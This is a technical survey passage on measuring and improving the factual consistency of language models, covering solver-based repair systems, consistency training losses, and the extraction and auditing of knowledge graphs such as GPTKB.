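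Hand-checked rules cover only the relations people have worked on. Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, replaced these rules with a separate natural language inference model, which takes two sentences and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Their system, ConCoRD, collects a few candidate answers to each question, uses the inference model to compare candidates for different questions, and then uses a MaxSAT solver to select one answer per question.

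One of their examples asks for the capitals of Afghanistan and Georgia, and the model's first choice for both is Tbilisi. ConCoRD scores a selection by multiplying the odds $p/(1-p)$ of the chosen answers, and multiplies by a further $1-q$ for a contradiction that the inference model reports with probability $q$. (Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of costs, as MaxSAT requires.) Suppose the model gives Tbilisi 60% and Kabul 40% for Afghanistan, and Tbilisi 90% and Atlanta 10% for Georgia, and the inference model is 95% sure that Tbilisi cannot be both capitals. If the two models count equally, the scores are:

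| Afghanistan | Georgia | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tbilisi | Tbilisi | 1.5 × 9 × 0.05 = 0.68 |
| Kabul | Tbilisi | 0.67 × 9 = 6.0 |
| Tbilisi | Atlanta | 1.5 × 0.11 = 0.17 |
| Kabul | Atlanta | 0.67 × 0.11 = 0.07 |

The solver picks Kabul and Tbilisi. Kabul had to be among the candidates, because ConCoRD cannot recover an answer the model never proposed. ConCoRD also doesn't keep the repaired answers for later questions.

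A third system, REFLEX, gets its rules from the model that answers the questions. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models with Rationality*, gave a model multiple-choice science questions and had it explain why each option might be true. For the option that giraffes give live birth, the model might write that mammals give live birth and that a giraffe is a mammal. The system then asks the model whether each statement is true and whether the statements imply the conclusion, and repeats the process for the new statements. It also adds the negation of every statement. The resulting graph averages more than 350 nodes per question.

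In an example from the REFLEX paper, the model labeled both "giraffes give live birth" and "spiders give live birth" as true, with higher confidence for spiders. It supported the spider answer with the statements that a spider is a rodent and that rodents give live birth. The solver compared everything in the graph and chose giraffes. REFLEX uses the repaired graph both to choose the answer and to show the reasons for it, but builds a new graph for each question.

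### How much the repairs improve the answers

Consistency for all three systems is the share of rules that the answers satisfy, counting only rules whose premise the system accepts. BeliefBank and ConCoRD measure accuracy with F1, which combines the share of affirmed statements that are true with the share of true statements that the system affirms. Most statements in their test are false, so a system that denied everything would have high ordinary accuracy but an F1 of zero. REFLEX reports the share of multiple-choice questions answered correctly.

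| System | Source of the rules | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeliefBank | Databases, with checks by hand | 72.5% → 97.0% | 69.3 → 86.6 (F1) |
| ConCoRD | A separate inference model | 83.5% → 92.0% | 83.1 → 91.4 (F1) |
| REFLEX | The answering model | 87.0% → 96.1% | 79.4% → 79.9% |

The ConCoRD figures are for the smaller of two models, and the REFLEX figures are for one of three sets of questions. On the other two sets, consistency rose by 8 and 11 points, while accuracy went from 74.0% to 75.0% and from 80.2% to 80.0%.

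BeliefBank and REFLEX achieve high consistency largely because their solvers enforce the same rules used to measure it. ConCoRD is a more informative test because its solver used the inference model's judgements, while Mitchell and colleagues measured consistency against the rules from BeliefBank.

Most of the improvement in BeliefBank came from the solver. On its own, it raised F1 to 85.8 and consistency to 96.0%, while adding relevant earlier answers to the prompts, without a solver, raised them to 79.5 and 81.0%. The solver was effective partly because the model's errors were mostly false positives. The model labeled about 98% of the true statements as true, but only about 54% of the statements it labeled as true were correct. For example, it labeled the statement that a poodle is a bathroom as true. Rules about mutually exclusive categories are well suited to removing such errors.

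The labels also favoured the solver. Kassner and colleagues labelled by hand only the statements that no other statement implied, then used the rules to infer the remaining labels. The solver used the same rules that had produced many of the labels, so the rise in F1 is weak evidence of how much a solver would help on facts that people had checked independently.

The gains of BeliefBank and ConCoRD are not directly comparable, although both used a question-answering model called Macaw on nearly the same facts. The uncorrected model scored 69.3 in the BeliefBank study and 83.1 in the ConCoRD study. When Mitchell and colleagues gave ConCoRD's solver the BeliefBank rules, F1 rose from 83.1 to 86.2, compared with a gain of 8 points when the rules came from the inference model. They suggest that estimating relations and discarding doubtful ones may work better than strictly following a fixed list.

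ConCoRD helped less with open questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. For these questions, the researchers also supplied a sentence containing information about the answer. In one example, a model first answered Canberra when asked for Australia's first capital, and a sentence about Melbourne corrected it. For the largest model tested, the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the right answer, rose only from 33.2 to 35.1. Always choosing the best of the model's four candidates would have scored 42.3.

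REFLEX made answers more consistent but hardly more accurate, probably because the rules came from the same model as the mistakes. In one case, the model correctly labeled as false the statement that river deltas always provide fresh water. But it also had two false beliefs with high confidence, that a river delta is a kind of reservoir and that a reservoir can always provide fresh water, and the solver changed the correct answer to fit them. In a sample of 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong, about 30% of the failures involved a missing rule and about 30% a false belief that the solver did not correct. Some of the rules were also wrong. For example, the model derived that some people don't mind not breathing for an hour from "Some people don't mind not moving for an hour" and "breathing is a kind of movement".

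BeliefBank needs new rules to cover a new relation, whereas ConCoRD and REFLEX can in principle handle any relation that can be stated in a sentence. In practice, ConCoRD's best inference model varied from task to task, and the researchers had to tune its weight. None of the three systems changes the answering model, so a user who bypasses the solver will get the original contradictions.

These results also come from older models. Macaw and Entailer, the model in REFLEX, are both based on T5, which Google released in 2019. Kassner and colleagues expected REFLEX to work on larger models but had not tested this. Research on the approach continues, and Richardson and colleagues group REFLEX with three papers from 2026 that combine language models with structured probabilistic inference. Current chat models make fewer errors of the kind that BeliefBank removed, so the gains measured from 2021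 to 2023 are not reliable estimates for them.

### Training on different wordings

A solver needs several answers to compare, but training can reduce disagreement within the model so that a single question is enough. Elazar and colleagues tried this with the paraphrases in ParaRel. They added a penalty to the training loss that grows when the model's predictions differ between wordings.

They could not use the top answers themselves, because a top answer changes abruptly and gives gradient descent no slope to follow. The loss compares the full probability distributions instead. If $Q_k$ is the distribution over the permitted objects for wording $k$, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the consistency loss adds up the divergence in both directions for every pair of wordings:

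$$L_c = \sum_{k<l} \left[ D(Q_k \,\|\, Q_l) + D(Q_l \,\|\, Q_k) \right]$$

Suppose a model gives NBC 70% and ABC 30% for one wording of a question about *Seinfeld*, and NBC 40% and ABC 60% for another. The loss for this pair is 0.38 (with natural logarithms). It falls to zero whenever the model gives the same probabilities for both wordings, whether they favour NBC, the correct network, or ABC.

The loss can also be large when the answers agree. If the model gives NBC a probability of 99% under one wording and 60% under the other, its top answer is the same, but the loss is 1.63. Training therefore pushes the model to be equally confident in its answer under every wording, which is a stricter requirement than giving the same answer.

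To preserve what the model already knew, Elazar and colleagues combined this loss with BERT's ordinary task of predicting hidden words, using text made from the same templates:

$$L = \lambda L_c + L_{\text{text}}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much the consistency loss counts. They trained BERT-base on only three relations (original language, original network and "named after") and tested it on 25 others:

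| Model | Accuracy, original wording | Consistency | Correct in every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base before this training | 45.6% | 58.2% | 27.3% |
| Both losses | 47.4% | 64.0% | 33.2% |
| Text loss only | 46.9% | 60.9% | 30.9% |
| Consistency loss only | 16.9% | 80.8% | 9.1% |
| Always the most common object | 24.4% | 100% | 24.4% |

Consistency also improved on relations that were absent from the training, and answers became slightly more accurate. But the text loss alone accounts for 2.7 of the 5.8 points of added consistency, so the new loss contributed only about half. When Elazar and colleagues trained the model further on a different task, answering questions about a passage, it did no better on reworded questions than ordinary BERT.

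Training with the consistency loss alone produced the most uniform but least accurate answers. A model can minimize this loss by giving similar predictions for every subject, which is close to what the model in the last row of the table does. The text loss prevents this by requiring the model to keep predicting particular words.

*UniArk* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2024) targets a related weakness. A model prefers some answers to others even when the subject is hidden, as in "The official language of ____ is ____". After ordinary training on facts, BERT-large's top answer was correct 12.8% of the time without seeing the subject. Such guesses depend on the template, so rewording a question can change them.

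Yang and colleagues trained small added layers and left the rest of the model fixed. One part of the training spread the probability evenly over the likely answers whenever the subject or the object was hidden. The other combined the predictions for a sentence with those for a version starting "It is true that", and subtracted those for a version starting "It is false that". The share of correct answers with the subject hidden fell to nearly zero. Consistency on ParaRel was 71.3%, compared with 65.2% for the same layers trained in the ordinary way, and F1 was 28.5, compared with 27.3. Adding a consistency loss like that of Elazar and colleagues, with one to five extra paraphrases, raised consistency only to about 71.8%.

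The tests used new wordings but not new relations, so they don't show that UniArk works on relations outside its training data. Some of the gain came from avoiding replies that name no entity. When the templates about official languages changed, the conventionally trained model sometimes switched from "Finnish" to "It". UniArk reduced such replies from 7.4% to 1.2% of predictions for that relation. Correcting them makes a model more useful but removes few real contradictions.

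### Training on wordings that cause errors

Hallucination-R1 uses reinforcement learning to train the model that rewords questions, not the model that answers them. Yu and colleagues started with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, which writes several rewordings of each question. The training method, GRPO, compares the rewordings' scores and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

In the first stage, a rewording gets one point if a judge model decides it keeps the original meaning, and up to one more if it differs from the other rewordings in the group. A rewording that changes the meaning gets nothing. In the second stage, another copy of the small Qwen model answers the rewording. A wrong answer adds one or two points, depending on how wrong it is, and a correct answer reduces the whole score to zero. The researchers needed the first stage because an untrained writer model changed the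 meaning too often, which would have left the second stage with few useful scores.

They then used the rewordings of questions from SimpleQuestions to fine-tune a separate answering model, Qwen3-8B, by ordinary supervised training. For the test, they had several models write up to eight rewordings of each question. The table shows accuracy before and after fine-tuning, with provocative rewordings from Hallucination-R1 and plainer ones from Qwen3-8B itself:

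| Questions and rewordings | Average accuracy | Correct in every rewording | Correct in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQuestions, provocative | 21.2% → 26.4% | 6.1% → 16.9% | 38.3% → 35.4% |
| SimpleQuestions, plain | 24.5% → 27.4% | 10.8% → 19.1% | 40.8% → 35.9% |
| PopQA, provocative | 14.3% → 17.0% | 3.8% → 8.1% | 24.3% → 23.0% |
| PopQA, plain | 17.1% → 18.7% | 9.2% → 12.9% | 24.5% → 23.0% |

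After training, the model answered a much larger share of questions correctly in every rewording, but a smaller share correctly in at least one. Yu and colleagues conclude that training mainly stabilised answers the model could already give, and did not add much knowledge. The fall in the last column need not mean that the model forgot facts, since eight varied answers offer more chances for a lucky guess than eight uniform ones. Average accuracy rose in all four tests, but by less than consistency did.

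The improvement carried over to rewordings by models that had not written the training data, and to PopQA, which was not used in training. This is good evidence that the model did not just learn one writer's style, but weaker evidence that the improvement extends to unseen relations, because the questions in both datasets are about single triples and the datasets may share relations. The main results compare the fine-tuned model only with the original, so some of the gain may come from extra training of any kind on short factual questions. In the ParaRel experiment, training without the consistency loss produced almost half of the improvement.

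### Training on logical rules

A model can give the same answer to every wording of a question and still break a logical rule. To prevent this, the training has to include the rule.

Deductive closure training, which Akyürek and colleagues proposed in 2024, resembles a solver followed by fine-tuning. The model writes statements that follow from or contradict some starting texts, and estimates how likely each statement is to be true. The method then selects the most probable set without contradictions and trains the model on it. If the starting texts come from a trusted source, the model can learn true facts along with their consequences. If the model wrote them itself, the selection depends on the model's confidence, and a confident error can survive, as the error about gills did at 0.95 confidence.

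The semantic loss puts the rule into the training directly. For a rule $F$, it is

$$L_{\text{rule}} = -\log P(F)$$

where $P(F)$ is the probability that the model's answers satisfy the rule, calculated by weighted model counting. Richardson and colleagues cite several groups that have trained language models with it, including Calanzone and colleagues in 2025.

In the earlier example of dogs and mammals, the premise had probability $p_1 = 0.8$ and the conclusion $p_2 = 0.6$, so $P(F) = 1 - p_1(1 - p_2) = 0.68$ and the loss is 0.39. Training can reduce the loss by making the model more confident that the animal is a mammal or less confident that it is a dog. Raising $p_2$ by 0.01 adds 0.008 to $P(F)$, while lowering $p_1$ by the same amount adds 0.004, so training pushes more strongly towards raising $p_2$.

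With a probability of 0.3 for the premise and 0.25 for the conclusion, the order is reversed. Raising the conclusion by 0.01 adds only 0.003 to the probability that the rule holds, while lowering the premise by 0.01 adds 0.0075. The loss now mainly lowers the model's probability that the animal is a dog, even if it is one. This happens whenever the two probabilities add up to less than one. Like a MaxSAT solver, the semantic loss favors the smallest change that fits the rule, which may be the wrong one.

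Including known facts in the training removes this ambiguity. If the training requires both that the animal is a dog and that the rule holds, the probability of satisfying both is $p_1 p_2$, and the loss can fall only if at least one of these probabilities rises. Richardson and colleagues show that ordinary next-token training has the same form, since it requires the model to accept every token in the observed text. Unlike a list of facts, the rule can teach the model a conclusion that no training sentence states.

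*Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) applies the method to implications, using known facts as premises. It reports that after a single training session, its models, called LoCo-LMs, outperformed models that rely on external solvers. When training data was scarce, LoCo-LMs were also more factual and consistent than models with standard fine-tuning. The true facts in the training data probably contributed to the gain in factuality, since the loss rewards only agreement with the rule.

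The paper also reports that the gains extend more systematically to unseen facts that are semantically similar to the training data. For example, a model trained on the properties of sparrows might answer more consistently about swallows. The ParaRel experiment tested a broader kind of transfer, to new relations. This result does not show whether training on implications between animal categories would make a model more consistent about marriages or capitals.

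## Extracting a knowledge graph by recursive questioning

ParaRel, RippleEdits and the other tests described so far use questions researchers chose in advance, so they cannot uncover beliefs that nobody thought to ask about. In recursive questioning, a program asks a model about one entity, stores the answers as triples, and then asks about the entities those triples mention. After enough rounds, the triples form a knowledge graph that researchers can search for gaps and contradictions.

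Suppose the first entity, or seed, is Alan Turing. The model might return (Alan Turing, educated at, King's College) and (Alan Turing, date of birth, 23 June 1912). The program stores both triples and checks which of their objects are named entities. It adds King's College to a queue of subjects to ask about, but not the date. The program works through the queue, and each answer can add new entities to it. Entities one link from the seed make up the first level, those two links away the second, and so on. The program stops when the queue is empty or the budget runs out. Finally, it merges names that seem to mean the same thing.

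### From LMCRAWL to GPTKB

*Crawling The Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models* (Cohen, Geva and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early version of this method, called LMCRAWL, and applied it to GPT-3. LMCRAWL first prompts GPT-3 for the relations that apply to an entity, then for the objects of each relation. For Turing and the relation "educated at", GPT-3 returned King's College and Sherborne School.

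The researchers took two precautions against errors in LMCRAWL. They gave the model example questions that GPT-3 had previously answered wrongly, with "Don't know" as the answer. They also filtered objects by paraphrase consistency. They had the model reword each relation, for example "profession" for "occupation", and kept an object only if at least two wordings produced it.

Across 100 seeds, with questions up to two links away, 82.0% of LMCRAWL's triples were correct, compared with 43.4% for a version without these precautions. For 20 very famous seeds, 90.9% of LMCRAWL's triples were correct. The researchers checked some triples by hand and the rest by searching Google. The search was somewhat too strict, since 22% of the triples it marked as wrong were right.

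The graphs were small, averaging about 70 facts for the seeds used in development. Cohen and colleagues stopped at two links because of the cost, and because a wrong object becomes the subject of further questions and can lead to more errors. They suggested checking relations such as "father of" and "child of" against each other, but left this for later work.

To reach a much larger scale, Hu and colleagues used one prompt per entity to elicit all of the model's knowledge about it. The prompt mentions 50 to 100 facts for very popular subjects and as few as 5 or 10 for less popular ones, and includes an instruction to return an empty list for unknown subjects. The model followed these hints closely. In the resulting graph, GPTKB, 860,000 entities have 10 triples and 66,000 have 50, and most of the others are near one of these numbers. The number of triples for an entity therefore depends partly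 on the prompt, not only on the model's knowledge.

Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *GPTKB v1.5*, repeated the extraction with a stronger model. Both extractions started from Vannevar Bush:

| | GPTKB | GPTKB v1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 |
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million |
| Entities | 2.9 million | 6.1 million |
| Relation names, before and after merging | 788,000 → 567,000 | 936,000 → 381,000 |
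| Time | 27 hours | 18 days |
| Cost | $3,500 | $14,136 |
| Sampled triples judged true | 31% | 75.5% |

The second extraction took over nine million calls to the model, according to *Introducing GPTKB to the Semantic Web*. Extraction is still far cheaper than building a graph by hand. Hu and colleagues estimate that the first graph cost $0.0001 per correct triple, compared with an earlier estimate of $2 to $6 per triple for manual construction.

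The last row of the table makes the first graph look worse than it is. The judge, another language model, called 7% of its triples false and 61% merely plausible, compared with 19.5% and 5% in v1.5. The first graph may have more triples rated plausible partly because 64% of its objects are dates, numbers or phrases instead of entities, compared with 41% in v1.5, and a phrase such as "various fish species" is hard to confirm or refute. The choice of model also matters. In a separate comparison on sets of about 20,000 entities, web searches confirmed 38% of the triples from GPT-4o-mini and 78% of those from the larger GPT-4o.

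### How merging creates and hides errors

A model that answers millions of separate prompts will not name things uniformly. GPT-4o-mini used "instanceOf", "isA" and "InstanceOf" for the same relation. To merge such names, Hu and colleagues go through them from the most to the least frequent. For each name $r$, their program finds the most similar name among those that are more frequent, where similarity is a score computed from numerical representations of the two texts. It merges them if the similarity exceeds

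$$\text{threshold}(r) = 1.4 \times \frac{\log f(r)}{\log f_{\max}}, \quad \text{kept between 0.75 and 0.95}$$

Here $f(r)$ is how often the name occurs and $f_{\max}$ is the count for the most frequent name. If $f_{\max}$ is three million, a name that occurs 100,000 times needs a similarity above 0.95 to merge, one that occurs 10,000 times needs 0.86, and one that occurs 1,000 times needs 0.75. Rare names therefore merge more easily, which removes clutter but increases the risk of merging different relations.

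Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, found that such errors had affected v1.5. The program had merged "founder" with "founder of", which have nearly the same wording but opposite directions. An example shows the effect:

| Model's answer | After merging |
|---|---|
| (Apple, founder, Steve Jobs) | (Apple, founder, Steve Jobs) |
| (Steve Jobs, founder of, Apple) | (Steve Jobs, founder, Apple) |

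Both answers are true and consistent with each other. After merging, the second triple lists Apple as the founder of Steve Jobs, so "founder" looks symmetric. "Author" and "abbreviation" also appeared symmetric for this reason. A researcher who saw only the finished graph could blame the model for a contradiction that the software introduced.

Merging entities is harder still. The program for the first GPTKB tried to merge only people. It compared two names if they had the same date of birth, and merged them if the names were similar enough and 30% of their triples were identical. If the model gives one date of birth for "John F. Kennedy" and another for "John Fitzgerald Kennedy", the program never compares the two names. The graph then contains two people with one date of birth each, so a search for people with two dates of birth misses the contradiction.

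Rivers and cities did not get this treatment. The first GPTKB has separate entries for "Elbe", "Elbe River", "River Elbe" and two other variants. Three of them give the river's length as 1,094 km and two as 1,091 km. The graph lists them as different rivers, but they are the same river, and GPT-4o-mini gave two different lengths for it under different names.

In v1.5, Ghosh and colleagues counted 124,000 entities that the model itself had listed as another name for some other entity. This is about 2% of all entities, and a minimum, because the model may not list every alias. They also found more than 4,000 family links in which a fictional character turned into a real person or the reverse. For example, the wife of Alexander Hamilton in the musical *Hamilton* is a character, but when the program later asks about "Eliza Hamilton" without that context, the model describes the historical woman.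 This error comes from losing information between questions rather than from a disagreement between answers.

### How accurate the graph is

To estimate the accuracy of v1.5, Ghosh and colleagues sampled 100 triples from each level beyond the seed. For each triple, they searched the web for the subject and object together and gave the first five excerpts to Llama 3.1 70B, which labelled the triple true, plausible or false. It labelled 75% of the triples true, and 80.5% either true or plausible.

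Hu and colleagues had used the same method on 1,000 random triples, with almost the same result, and had also checked 100 triples by hand. They judged 75% correct, 14% incorrect, and the rest undecidable, mostly because part of the triple made no sense. The manual and automatic checks found similar shares of true triples, which is reassuring, though a sample of 100 has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The automatic check may also have rejected some true facts because the search excerpts didn't mention them, as happened with LMCRAWL.

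Accuracy was highest for locations (75.7%) and lowest for sports (67.5%). It did not fall noticeably with distance from the seed, although the deeper levels contained fewer entities that appear in Wikidata. There was therefore no sign that GPT-4.1's errors multiplied from one question to the next, at least over ten levels.

Ghosh and colleagues contrast the 75% with GPT-4.1's 90.2% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and conclude that the model's factual knowledge is less accurate than benchmarks suggest. But recognising an answer is easier than producing one, and the extraction also encourages the model to list every fact it can about obscure subjects.

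The researchers examined 50 triples that they could not verify by hand. In 32 of them, the object was wrong but usually related to the right one. For example, the model named William McKinley as the current representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district. Another nine had subjects that were obscure, ambiguous or non-existent. The last nine had a dubious relation, such as a television series whose "method" is its IMDb identification number. The researchers attribute these mostly to faulty merging. If the same proportions hold for all the triples not judged true, faulty merging produced roughly 4% to 5% of the graph's triples. The model's original answer may have been correct in some of these cases.

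### Separate clusters by language

The prompts for v1.5 were in English, and so is 91.5% of the content. The rest is spread over many languages and has few links back to English. When Ghosh and colleagues followed paths from an English entity to a non-English one, only 22.6% of the paths returned to a statement in English. For Japanese, Chinese and Hebrew entities, the figure was below 10%. They take this as strong evidence that the model organises much of its non-English knowledge in separate clusters.

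The procedure could produce the same pattern even if the model doesn't store facts separately by language. Once the model returns a name in Japanese script, the next prompt contains that name, which makes an answer in Japanese more likely, and the objects in that answer lead to more Japanese prompts. Tokyo would then appear twice, under its English and Japanese names, with different neighbours. Researchers could test this by asking about the same entities under their English names. If the model returned the same facts in English, the clusters would reflect the language of the questions rather than how the model stores facts.

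### Links that exist in only one direction

Marriage is symmetric, so every spouse triple should have a matching triple with the two people swapped. In the first GPTKB, Hu and colleagues found a match for only 8,000 of 318,000 spouse triples, or 2.5%. Of 61,000 triples that name a company's parent company, 6,000 had a matching triple that named the subsidiary. In GPTKB v1.5, 16% of spouse triples and 23% of sibling triples had a match. The sibling figure was the highest among the 20 most frequent symmetric relations.

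The reverse of a spouse triple can be missing even when the model would not reject the marriage. The program may never have queried the model about the second person, especially if that person first appeared at the last level. If it did, the model's output may have omitted the first person or used a different name for them, so that the two triples don't match. Ghosh and colleagues note that merging aliases could increase the number of complete pairs.

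To check whether incomplete questioning explained the missing reverse triples, they took 100 spouse triples that lacked one and asked GPT-4.1 for it directly. The model returned the expected name in 9% of cases and nothing in 13%. They report that it hallucinated an answer in the remaining 78%, and conclude that it "cannot judge relation symmetry".

The experiment shows that most of the missing links are not accidental omissions, since 91 of the 100 remained missing when the model had only one question to answer. But it does not test whether the model understands symmetry, because a model can reverse a fact in its prompt and still be unable to recall the name from its weights, as the reversal experiments with GPT-3 showed.

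Putting the fact in the prompt would separate the two explanations. Suppose the graph links A to B as a spouse but not B to A:

| Prompt | If the model only fails to recall | If it does not grasp symmetry |
|---|---|---|
| Who is B's spouse? | Wrong or no answer | Wrong or no answer |
| A's spouse is B. Who is B's spouse? | A | Wrong or no answer |
| A's spouse is B. Is A the spouse of B's? | Yes | Unreliable |
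| A's mother is B. Is A the mother of B? | No | Unreliable |

Only the first prompt resembles what the researchers asked, and both explanations predict the same result for it. The last prompt is a control, because a model that simply copies names or agrees with everything would pass the two prompts before it.

The 9% may also underestimate how well the model recalls spouses. All 100 links had already failed once, so they were harder than average. Some of the original triples were probably false, and if the model had invented the marriage between A and B, there was nothing to recall when it was asked about B. B may also have married more than once, so a different name could be correct. Given these complications, a failure of recall is enough to explain the result.

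### What changes when the extraction runs again

If a graph represents what a model believes, a second extraction should produce much the same graph. An unrestricted run costs over $14,000, so Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, tested this by restricting the questions to one topic at a time. They chose ancient Babylon, the American sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* and the German share index DAX 40, and ran the extraction ten times for each with GPT-4.1-mini. They kept the prompts and the seed the same and set the temperature to zero, so the model should always have picked the most probable token.

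They compared the entities from each pair of runs with the Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of names in both lists by the number in either:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

In their example, one run finds Hammurabi, Marduk Temple and Nebuchadnezzar, and another finds Hammurabi and Temple of Marduk. The lists share one of four distinct names, so the overlap is 0.25. This measure treats the two names for the temple as different entities, so a second measure counts names as matching if their numerical representations have a similarity of at least 0.95. By that measure, two of the three names in the first run and both names in the second have a match, for an average of 83%.

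The Jaccard overlap is easy to misread. If two lists of equal length share a fraction $x$ of their names, then $J = x/(2-x)$, so an overlap of one third means that each list shares half of its names with the other. The fourth column below applies this conversion, to allow a comparison with the matches by meaning:

| Topic | Entities per run | Jaccard overlap | Names repeated exactly in another run | Names with a match by meaning |
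|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancient Babylon | 1,670 | 0.33 | about 50% | 58% |
| *The Big Bang Theory* | 163 | 0.41 | about 58% | 61% |
| DAX 40 | 274 | 0.51 | about 68% | 69% |

The runs differed mainly in which entities they reached. The last two columns show that allowing for different expressions adds only one to eight percentage points, which seems to contradict Giordano and Razniewski's conclusion that the extracted knowledge is consistent but expressed in different ways. When they looked more closely at two of the Babylon runs, they found a match by meaning for only 152 of the 1,060 entities in the first run whose names were missing from the second.

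They also looked into why 20 of the entities were missing. For ten, the second run lacked every entity that had led to them in the first. For three, the program had reached an entity that could have led to them, at least under a similar name, but the model's output had not included the link. Five were present under another name, such as "Marduk" without the title "God", and two were phrases the program had not treated as named entities. One omission can thus remove a whole branch of the graph, because the program never queries the model about anything beyond it. None of the 20 cases involved a contradiction.

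Individual entries varied just as much. The model returned between 14 and 40 triples about Hammurabi, and the longest list contained all 14 from the shortest. The Celestial Bull had the same seven triples in two runs and none in the other eight. Popular entities were more stable. The overlap was 0.51 for the quarter of Babylonian entities with the most statements in Wikidata, and 0.22 for entities that Wikidata does not contain.

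Changing the seed from Hammurabi to an obscure deity or object left the average overlap at 0.33, and raising the temperature to 1 gave 0.32. Changing the language had a much larger effect. The number of entities ranged from 412 in Turkish to 11,759 in Italian, and the overlap was only 0.06 after machine translation into English. Translation noise explains some of this low overlap, but matches by meaning also fell to 28%.

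### Extractions that do not end

All 30 standard runs emptied their queues and stopped by themselves. In the test of ten languages, the English runs took about three hours, but the Italian, German and French runs were still going when the researchers stopped them after 96 hours. The model kept producing longer variants of existing names. For example, the Italian for "government of Elam" led to "government of Elam during the Babylonian period", which the program treated as a new entity.

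Whether a run ended also depended on the model. Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b finished in about an hour. After 96 hours, Llama 4 Scout had produced 440,000 entities on ancient Babylon, and DeepSeek-R1 had produced 190,000. Many of these entities were off topic, such as Iraq's central bank, or were invented Wikidata identification numbers. A small European model, Teuken 7B, kept adding "mu" to the end of a king's name, creating a new entity each time. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that a tendency to hallucinate keeps such runs going, but could not rule out that the runs would eventually have ended.

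The Babylon runs that finished with GPT-4.1-mini needed about 20 levels. Giordano and Razniewski infer that if a general extraction stops early at level $n$, only the topics it reached by level $n - 20$ are likely to be complete. GPTKB and GPTKB v1.5 both stopped at level 10, so by this rule neither can be assumed to cover any topic completely. Both graphs are likely to be missing links, however consistent the model is.

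### Combining several runs

Keeping only what several runs have in common makes the result more stable. Giordano and Razniewski took the entities common to runs 1 to 3 and compared them with those common to runs 4 to 6 and those common to runs 7 to 9. The share with a match by meaning rose from 58% to 75%, but coverage fell, with 564 to 689 entities in the combined lists instead of about 1,670.

The released graphs contain only the triples that appeared in at least three of the ten runs. For Babylon, 12,738 of 53,320 different triples met this threshold, and only 1,160 appeared in all ten runs.

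A rule of this kind removes rare answers but can leave contradictions in place. If the model gave Florence as someone's birthplace in six runs and Rome in four, both triples would pass. The rule also keeps any error that the model repeats. The researchers did not check whether the surviving triples were true. A majority rule for single-answer relations would select either Florence or Rome, though it could select the wrong one.

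### Telling the sources of disorder apart

An extracted graph can look inconsistent because the program did not ask enough questions, because merging distorted the answers, or because the model's answers conflict. Different evidence bears on each:

| Source of disorder | How to detect it | Findings so far |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete questioning | Ask directly for what is missing | 9 of 100 missing spouse links returned; 13 of 20 missing Babylonian entities lay beyond a missing entity or link |
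| Faulty merging | Compare the graph with the model's original triples | "Founder" merged with "founder of"; dubious relations in 9 of 50 unverified triples |
| Conflicting answers | Look for original triples that cannot all be true, and repeat the questions | Two lengths for the Elbe; up to 78 of 100 reversed spouse questions |

The spouse questions are the most likely to show widespread conflict in the model's answers. If GPT-4.1 affirms that A's spouse is B and then names someone else as B's spouse, the answers conflict even if the first one was false, unless B had more than one spouse. The audit does not report how many of the 78 wrong answers involved people with more than one spouse, so 78 is an upper limit on the number of contradictions. The 13 empty answers are not contradictions.

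A more direct measure would be the number of entities with two birthplaces or two dates of birth in the original triples. It would probably still miss most of the inconsistency that ParaRel measures. GPTKB prompts the model about each entity once, in one wording, and the model generates all of the entity's triples in a single reply, so any birthplace it has already given is in its context. A contradiction is more likely to appear between two entries, such as those for a husband and wife or for two names of the same river. Researchers would find many more contradictions by repeating the extraction with reworded prompts, which Giordano and Razniewski leave for future work.

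### Epistemic twins and newer extractions

Razniewski, Ghosh and colleagues propose making such graphs a general tool for studying language models (*Epistemic Twins*, 2026). An epistemic twin is a large, human-readable approximation of what a model knows or believes. They argue that with benchmarks and studies of a model's internals, researchers can find only what they already know to look for, while a twin lets them browse the model's beliefs without a hypothesis. A list of prepared questions could easily miss a pattern like the preference for female entries in v1.5 (1.16 for every male one, among entities with a stated gender).

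Two extractions from the same model, with the same prompt and seed, share only half to two thirds of their entities, so calling a graph a "twin" overstates what the repeated runs support. A single graph is better understood as a large sample of the model's answers under one elicitation. Such a sample can still support statistics about millions of entries, but a missing triple is weak evidence that the model cannot state that fact.

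Newer projects change parts of the procedure. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) describes a graph of 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million entities, built by a program that merges names during extraction instead of afterwards. Its website lets readers inspect the decisions about which names refer to the same entity, which should help a reader who finds a contradiction check whether a faulty merge produced it. *The Canonical Order Problem* (2026) studies how models list the objects of many-answer relations before anyone builds a graph from the lists, so merging can't affect its results.

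*LLMPEDIA* (2026) applies the idea to whole articles. The project had three families of models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, and checked the claims in a sample. It reports that the most common failure was omission, not error. That fits a failure of recall, but it contrasts with GPT-4.1's answers about missing spouses, where wrong answers outnumbered empty ones six to one. A model writing an article can leave out whatever it does not remember, whereas a question about a particular spouse puts more pressure on it to give a name.

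## Whether inconsistent beliefs can form one graph

A knowledge graph can contain both (X, place of birth, Lyon) and (X, place of birth, Nice). They conflict only under the rule that a person has one birthplace. So a model's answers can form one graph even if they are inconsistent. It is harder to tell whether that graph describes the model's beliefs or predicts its next answer.

### Recording, describing and predicting

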